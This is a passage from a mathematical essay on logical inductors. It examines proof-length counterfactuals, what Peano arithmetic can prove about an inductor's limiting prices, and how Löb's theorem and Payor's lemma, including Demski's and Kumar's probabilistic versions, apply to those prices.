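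Two proposals keep the inductor but avoid dividing directly by the condition's probability. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, describes a sequence of agents that learn from earlier agents' actions and various traders' predictions. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* uses an inductor to build a random variable that is approximately independent of another, given some chosen sentences, and defines counterfactuals using that variable. Under this definition, an assumption that the inductor has learned is false need not lead to a contradiction.

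The variant in *Counterfactual Induction* uses proof lengths. The paper first tries to measure a sentence φ, in the imaginary world where ψ is true, by dividing the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from ψ and φ together by the length of the shortest such proof from ψ alone. With invented lengths, the Fermat example might look like this.

| Sentence φ added to ψ | Shortest contradiction | Value of φ |
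|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 symbols | – |
| 1+1=3 | 1,000 symbols | 0.1% |
| Every elliptic curve is modular | 200,000 symbols | 20% |
| Some elliptic curve is not modular | 800,000 symbols | 80% |
| The continuum hypothesis | 1,000,000 symbols | 100% |
| The negation of the continuum hypothesis | 1,000,000 symbols | 100% |

The middle rows match the mathematician's answer in 1993. The last two rows show a defect, because the values for the continuum hypothesis and its negation add up to 200%. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that ZFC neither proves nor refutes. It presumably has no bearing on Fermat's last theorem, so neither it nor its negation shortens the proof of a contradiction, and this is why the values add up to more than 100%.

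The essay therefore treats proof length only as an upper limit on the value and adds three rules. The values of a sentence and its negation must add up to one, sentences that are equivalent by the rules for connectives must have equal values, and the value of "φ or χ" must not exceed the sum of the values of φ and χ. Values that satisfy these rules need not be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events occurs, and every claim that it is among a given one, two or three of them has the value 1/2. Any probability distribution prices the four claims that name three events at $3 in total, although they are worth $2. A trader who sells all four gains a dollar. The essay conjectures that suitable values always exist but could not show that the rule for "or" is compatible with the others.

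*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues, against a conjecture of Scott Garrabrant's, that proof length can also mislead. In its example, an agent receives 10 for action 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and 5 for any other action. The agent takes action 1 exactly when PA proves that doing so would yield 10. ZFC proves that PA is consistent and that the agent does not take action 1. Intuitively, action 1 would have yielded 10.

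Yet a short proof shows that taking action 1 implies receiving 0. If the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it does so and that it receives 10. PA then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem PA is inconsistent, and the agent receives 0. An inductor over PA, to which the closure theorem does apply, gives the same answer. PA cannot refute that the agent takes action 1, because a refutation would again let PA prove its own consistency. The inductor therefore reaches probability one for "the agent receives 0" given that action.

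## What the axioms can prove about the inductor's own limits

The last example depended on Gödel's second theorem, which implies that PA cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem also limits what PA can prove about a logical inductor. An inductor is a program, so arithmetic sentences can describe its prices, and PA may or may not prove those sentences.

### Facts about the inductor and proofs in PA

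PA can prove the value of any single price. If the price of "1+1=2" is 93 cents on day 40, PA proves this by tracing the program's run. The claim that the price of "1+1=2" tends to one is stronger, and no finite calculation settles it, because it means that for every margin there is a day after which the price stays within that margin of one.

Garrabrant and colleagues assume that PA is consistent when they prove the claim, and also when they prove that a sentence's limiting probability is one if and only if PA proves the sentence. PA can presumably carry out both proofs with "PA is consistent" as an assumption, since they need only fractions, finite lists of trades and finite parts of worlds. The rest of this section takes that for granted. But PA can't prove its own consistency. To prove the claim outright, PA must also cover the case in which it is inconsistent, and whether the claim holds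 in that case depends on what the program would do.

### An instruction that never runs

The published algorithm doesn't specify what happens if the deductive process becomes contradictory. Budgeter scales each trader's orders by the smallest of several factors, one for each plausible world. After a contradiction, there would be no plausible worlds and so no smallest factor. A programmer could add an instruction to set every price to 0 from then on, or to set every price to 1 instead.

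If PA is consistent, the extra instruction never runs, and the two programs print the same prices forever. But PA proves different things about them, because it can't rule out that the instruction runs.

For the all-zero program, the sentence "if PA proves 0=1, then the price of 0=1 tends to one" is true because PA doesn't prove 0=1. But PA can prove from the program's code that if PA proves 0=1, every price tends to zero. If PA proved both sentences, it would also prove that it does not prove 0=1, which would be a proof of its own consistency. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove the first sentence. For the same reason, PA can't even prove that the price of "1+1=2" tends to one under this program.

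For the all-one program, PA proves the full "if and only if" for every sentence by considering two cases:

- If PA is consistent, the published proofs apply.
- If PA is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, and the program ends with every price at one.

Only one direction of the equivalence depends on the instruction. The other direction, "If the limit is one, then PA proves the sentence", holds trivially when PA is inconsistent, whatever the program does, because an inconsistent PA proves every sentence. A defect of the all-one program is that PA cannot prove that the price of "0=1" tends to zero, because that price would end at one if PA were inconsistent.

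### What an inductor expects of its own prices

The choice of instruction also affects the inductor's beliefs about itself. Garrabrant and colleagues state these beliefs using the expected value on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1, written E_n(X). It is the average price that day of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n−1)/n" (Definition 4.8.2). An inductor that was certain on day 10 that X is 0.75 would price the first eight sentences at $1 and the last two at $0, so its expected value would be 0.8. The rounding error shrinks as n grows.

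Theorem 4.11.1 (Introspection) concerns the inductor's beliefs about its current prices. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be sentences that a computer can write out quickly. If P_n(φ_n) lies between two bounds a and b on every day, then the day-n price of the sentence "P_n(φ_n) is between a and b" tends to one. If P_n(φ_n) always lies outside the bounds, that price tends to zero. The theorem does not cover cases where P_n(φ_n) is within a small margin of a bound, a margin that shrinks to zero over time. This exception is necessary because an inductor prices sentences about their own price very close to the threshold they mention.

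The inductor's expectation of today's price therefore approaches today's price (Theorem 4.11.3). Its expectation of a later price also approaches today's price: if f is a suitable computable function that maps each day n to a later day f(n), then E_n(P_{f(n)}(φ_n)) approaches P_n(φ_n) (Theorem 4.12.2). An inductor thus learns not to price a sentence at 40 cents while expecting its price to be 90 cents on day f(n).

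Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether this can be extended from later days to the limit. Is there a logical inductor over PA such that, for every sentence φ:

1. PA proves that P∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1, and
2. E_n(P∞(φ)) − P_n(φ) tends to zero as n grows?

Theorem 4.12.2 doesn't resolve this, because no program can compute the limit. Garrabrant considered the all-zero program. It satisfies the first condition, since PA can prove that prices converge whether or not PA is consistent, but it fails the second. Suppose again that the inductor gives "PA is consistent" a limiting probability of 80%. PA proves that the limit for "1+1=2" is one if PA is consistent and zero if it is not, so every sentence of the form "P∞(1+1=2) > i/n" in the definition of the expected value is equivalent to "PA is consistent". The expected limit therefore tends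 to 80%, while the price of "1+1=2" tends to one.

The all-one program passes this test but fails on "0=1". The price of that sentence tends to zero, but its expected limit tends to 20%, the probability that every price ends at one.

### Continuing with a consistent theory

Garrabrant suggested starting instead from a deductive process that accepts a sentence only if it is compatible with everything accepted before. A commenter proposed a version that, if it ever became contradictory, would go back to the last consistent day and from then on add the first compatible sentence in alphabetical order each day. We call the resulting inductor the continuing program. If PA is consistent, the continuing program has the same prices as the other two programs.

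PA can prove that this process never contradicts itself, and hence that the prices converge to a coherent limit. It can also prove that the limit for "1+1=2" is one. This is because the process accepts that theorem by some day, PA can check by calculation that no contradiction has appeared by then, and the process never drops a sentence it accepted before a contradiction. PA proves in the same way that the limit for "0=1" is zero. The continuing program therefore passes both tests that the constant instructions failed.

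For the remaining case, independent sentences, the commenter argued that for any φ and any margin ε, PA proves for all but finitely many days n that P_n(φ) is within ε of P∞(φ). The second condition would then follow by provability induction, but the commenter later marked this step as false. PA proves that prices eventually stay close to their limit, but this doesn't mean it can prove, for any particular day, that the price is already close.

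PA can't prove that the current price of an independent sentence φ is close to its limit, P∞(φ). Suppose the price is near 80% and PA proved that the limit is within 10 percentage points of it. PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, P∞(φ) is zero or one, because the deductive process would continue after the contradiction and eventually accept either φ or its negation. The bound rules out both values, so PA would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

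To meet the second condition, the inductor would have to give the right average value to limits set by an arbitrary alphabetical rule, and the construction doesn't ensure this. The commenter reported a modified proof for PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", but took it as a sign that the construction was broken.

The commenter had earlier considered freezing all prices when a contradiction appears. If PA were inconsistent, the limit would then be the price on some particular later day. But for any computable f, the inductor learns to expect no contradiction by day f(n), so Theorem 4.12.2 never applies to that later day. The commenter couldn't make this work but thought something similar might.

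The commenter also conjectured that the consistency of PA makes no difference to expected prices on later days, unlike the expected limiting price: E_n(P_{f(n)}(φ)), conditional on "PA is consistent", should approach P_n(φ). The proof sketched in the thread relies on the limit and so has the same problem, but a more direct proof works. Suppose the price of φ converges to 80%. For all large enough n, the sentence "the price of φ on day f(n) is between 79% and 81%" is true, and PA can verify it by calculation. By provability induction, the day-n price of this sentence tends to one. Since "PA is consistent" has a positive limiting probability, conditioning on it does not change this result, and neither does conditioning on "PA is inconsistent". The same reasoning applies to any narrower range around 80%.

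The thread does not settle Garrabrant's question, which asks for a single inductor that meets both conditions for every sentence.

### Löb's theorem

Under the all-one program, PA proves that "the limit of x is one" is equivalent to "PA proves x", so known theorems about provability apply to the limit. The most important of them is due to Martin Löb, who published it in 1955. Write □x for the arithmetic sentence "PA proves x", and ⊢x for the fact that PA does prove x. Löb's theorem states:

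**If ⊢ □x → x, then ⊢ x.**

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves x, then x" only for sentences x that it already proves, even though PA presumably proves only truths. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where x is "0=1", since "if PA proves 0=1, then 0=1" is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

The proof uses three rules:

- **Necessitation:** if ⊢ x, then ⊢ □x.
- **Distributivity:** ⊢ □(x → y) → (□x → □y).
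- **Internal necessitation:** ⊢ □x → □□x.

It runs as follows.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "□ψ → x".
2. So ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → x). Necessitation and two uses of distributivity give ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □x).
3. By internal necessitation, ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. Together with step 2, this gives ⊢ □ψ → □x.
4. We assumed that ⊢ □x → x, so ⊢ □ψ → x.
5. The sentence in step 4 is equivalent to ψ, so ⊢ ψ. By necessitation, ⊢ □ψ.
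6. Steps 4 and 5 give ⊢ x.

### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma has a similar conclusion but a shorter proof:

**If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.**

1. If x is true, then so is any implication that ends in x, so ⊢ x → (□x → x).
2. By necessitation and distributivity, ⊢ □x → □(□x → x).
3. We assumed that ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, so ⊢ □x → x.
4. By necessitation, ⊢ □(□x → x).
5. Step 4 and the assumption give ⊢ x.

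In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski calls □x "belief", □x → x "reliability" and □(□x → x) "trust". Löb's theorem then makes trust equivalent to belief. By Payor's lemma, if trust in x provably implies x, then x is provable. The lemma's proof needs neither internal necessitation nor a self-referential sentence.

Demski argues that Löb's theorem can't carry over to probabilities, because a person can be almost certain that "if I consider x likely, then x is true" while thinking x very unlikely. Someone who gives x a probability of 2%, for example, can be sure of this conditional because they don't consider x likely. He finds Payor's lemma more promising.

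Much of the interest in the two results comes from game theory. Suppose several players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove E, the sentence "everyone cooperates". Then ⊢ □E → E, so by Löb's theorem ⊢ E, and they all cooperate. Demski considers this fragile because it can fail if one player reasons with PA and another with a slightly stronger theory, even if both are confident in both theories. Andrew Critch proposed using Payor's lemma instead, with players who cooperate if they know that a shared belief in E would make E true. Demski would like a version in which high probability can replace proof.

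### Replacing proof with high probability

In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023), Demski adds a symbol p for probability to the language and writes B(x) for "p(x) > c", where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1, such as 90%. He assumes two rules:

- If ⊢ x, then ⊢ p(x) = 1.
- If ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ p(x) ≤ p(y).

The first rule gives necessitation for B. The second gives what Demski calls weak distributivity, which says that if ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ B(x) → B(y). The proof of Payor's lemma uses distributivity only once, in step 2, where PA has already proved the implication. Weak distributivity is therefore enough, and the lemma holds with B in place of □.

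Full distributivity can fail. If c is 90%, and "x → y" and x each have a probability of 91%, the probability of y can be as low as 82%. In general, p(y) need only exceed 2c − 1. Löb's proof needs full distributivity in step 2, because that step's second use of distributivity applies to "□ψ → x", which PA has not yet proved.

Demski was unsure whether his rules were reasonable. A function that gives every sentence probability one satisfies both, so he considered adding a rule to exclude it, followed by another that a full theory of probability would need:

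- If ⊢ not x, then ⊢ p(x) = 0.
- ⊢ p(x) + p(y) = p(x and y) + p(x or y).

He didn't know whether all four rules were consistent together, because sentences can refer to their own probabilities. *Payor's Lemma*, a wiki entry last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility.

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to avoid the problem by working in a probabilistic logic that Paul Christiano proposed in 2012 and that was already known to be consistent. That logic has a reflection principle: if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then P gives probability one to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". Kumar derives necessitation and weak distributivity from this principle and the further assumption that P(φ) is one if and only if the theory proves φ.

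Demski objected in a comment that the further assumption is false in Christiano's logic. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "P(L) < 1". If P(L) were below one, the reflection principle would give probability one to "P(L) < 1", and so to L, which is a contradiction. L therefore has probability one but is false, so a theory that proves only truths cannot prove it. In October 2024, Kumar added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" but standing by some of its core intuitions.

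For logical inductors, Kumar's further assumption is a theorem about P∞, and the reflection principle fails instead. Let L now be equivalent to "P∞(L) < 1", and assume that PA proves only truths. If PA proved L, then P∞(L) would be one and L would be false, so PA doesn't prove L. By non-dogmatism, P∞(L) is below one, so L is true. The reflection principle would then require P∞(L) to be one, so it fails. The introspection theorem gives an approximate reflection principle for each day's prices, but no exact one holds in the limit. Under the all-one program, PA proves that L is equivalent to "PA does not prove L", so L is a Gödel sentence.

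Kumar applies the lemma to three players with thresholds a, b and c for cooperation. Let E be the statement that all three cooperate, and let e be the highest threshold. Each player cooperates if it gives a probability above its own threshold to "if E has probability above e, then E". By the lemma, E is provable. A commenter extended this to players who cooperate only with some probability when their threshold is met. If each of those probabilities is above two thirds, the chance of all three cooperating is above some positive number w. Demski noted that PA then proves only that the players give E a probability above w, so whether we should expect cooperation depends on how good their estimates are.

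### The rules applied to the limit

We can test Demski's rules by taking p(x) to be a logical inductor's P∞(x). If PA is consistent, the three programs have the same limits, but their test results differ because the rules concern what PA can prove.

The continuing program satisfies all four rules. PA proves that the program's limit is coherent and, for each theorem, proves that the theorem has entered the process by some specific day. This answers Demski's question about whether his four rules are consistent. They are if PA is, because PA already satisfies them when p stands for this program's limit. Payor's lemma therefore holds for "the limiting probability is above 90%", but Löb's theorem does not. PA proves that the limit of "0=1" is zero, so it proves "if the limit of 0=1 is above 90%, then 0=1", but it doesn't prove 0=1.

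Even Payor's lemma fails under the all-zero program. Let x be "PA is consistent". PA proves that if any sentence has a limit above 90%, then PA is consistent, because otherwise every limit would be zero. So PA proves B(B(x) → x) → x, but it does not prove x.

Löb's theorem for B and Payor's lemma both hold under the all-one program. Suppose ⊢ B(x) → x. For this program, PA proves that every theorem has limit one, so ⊢ □x → B(x). Together these give ⊢ □x → x, and the original form of Löb's theorem gives ⊢ x. Payor's lemma holds because the program satisfies Demski's first two rules.

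| | All-zero | All-one | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| If ⊢ x, then ⊢ P∞(x) = 1 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| If ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ P∞(x) ≤ P∞(y) | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| If ⊢ not x, then ⊢ P∞(x) = 0 | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| PA proves "for every x, P∞(x) = 1 if and only if PA proves x" | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Löb's theorem for "P∞(x) > 90%" | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Payor's lemma for "P∞(x) > 90%" | Fails | Holds | Holds |

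The continuing program fails in the fourth row even though PA proves, for each theorem separately, that its limit is one. The general claim that every theorem has limit one also implies that if PA proves "0=1", then "0=1" has limit one. PA proves that this limit is zero, so from the general claim it could prove that it does not prove "0=1".

Whether a logical inductor satisfies Demski's rules therefore depends on whether we require only that its limits obey them or also that PA can prove they do. Theorem 4.1.2 shows that the limits of every inductor over PA obey the rules: theorems have limit one, and x has no higher a limit than y whenever PA proves that x implies y. Whether PA can prove this depends on an instruction that never runs.

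### The rules applied to a single day

On a fixed day n, the rules fail even without the second ⊢. The market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct still assigns probability zero to most theorems on any day.

The price of x can also exceed the price of y when x implies y. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an inductor that takes more than 17 days to learn how "and" works for two sentences φ and ψ. On day 17, "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents and ψ one cent. With a threshold of 5%, B holds for "φ and ψ" but not for ψ, so weak distributivity fails.

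Such errors shrink over time. Theorem 4.8.10 implies that if a computer can quickly write out a sequence of provable implications x_n → y_n, then any amount by which P_n(x_n) exceeds P_n(y_n) tends to zero. But an error can recur forever, because if x and y both have limiting probability c, the price of x may be just above c and the price of y just below it on infinitely many days.

Payor's lemma can also fail on an early day. Suppose every price on day 1 is zero, let x be "0=1", and let B_1(x) stand for "P_1(x) > c". PA proves that the day-1 price of "B_1(x) → x" is zero, so it refutes B_1(B_1(x) → x). It therefore proves B_1(B_1(x) → x) → x, which is the lemma's hypothesis, but it doesn't prove x.

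For any particular x whose limit is not exactly c, however, the lemma holds from some day on. If PA proves x, there is nothing to show. If PA does not prove x, there are two cases, with B_n(x) standing for "P_n(x) > c":

- **The limit of x is below c.** On every late enough day, PA can calculate that B_n(x) is false, so "B_n(x) → x" is a theorem. By provability induction, its day-n price tends to one.
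- **The limit of x is above c.** On every late enough day, PA can calculate that B_n(x) is true, so "B_n(x) → x" is provably equivalent to x. Its day-n price therefore tends to the limit of x, which is above c.

Either way, the price of "B_n(x) → x" eventually stays above c, and PA can prove this by calculation for each such day. If PA also proved that B_n(B_n(x) → x) implies x, it would prove x, which it does not. The lemma's assumption is therefore false for x from some day on, so x is not a counterexample.

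Löb's theorem still fails for B_n, no matter how large n is. If x is unprovable and its limit is below c, then for every late enough day n, PA refutes B_n(x) and so proves "B_n(x) → x", but it never proves x. Demski described this situation, in which someone is sure that their belief about x is accurate but thinks x is unlikely.

In his 2023 post, Demski counts this failure partly as an advantage, because Löb's theorem is the main obstacle to a reasoner's trust in its own conclusions. PA can prove "if PA proves x, then x" only when it proves x. A logical inductor can give weight to its later prices without such a restriction. By Theorem 4.12.4 (Self-Trust), an inductor's probability on day n for φ_n, given that the price of φ_n on day f(n) will be above 95%, is roughly at least 95%, even if the price of φ_n on day n is low. The exact theorem replaces the sharp 95% threshold with a gradual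 one, because the sharp version would fail when φ_n is the sentence "the price of φ_n on day f(n) will be below 95%".
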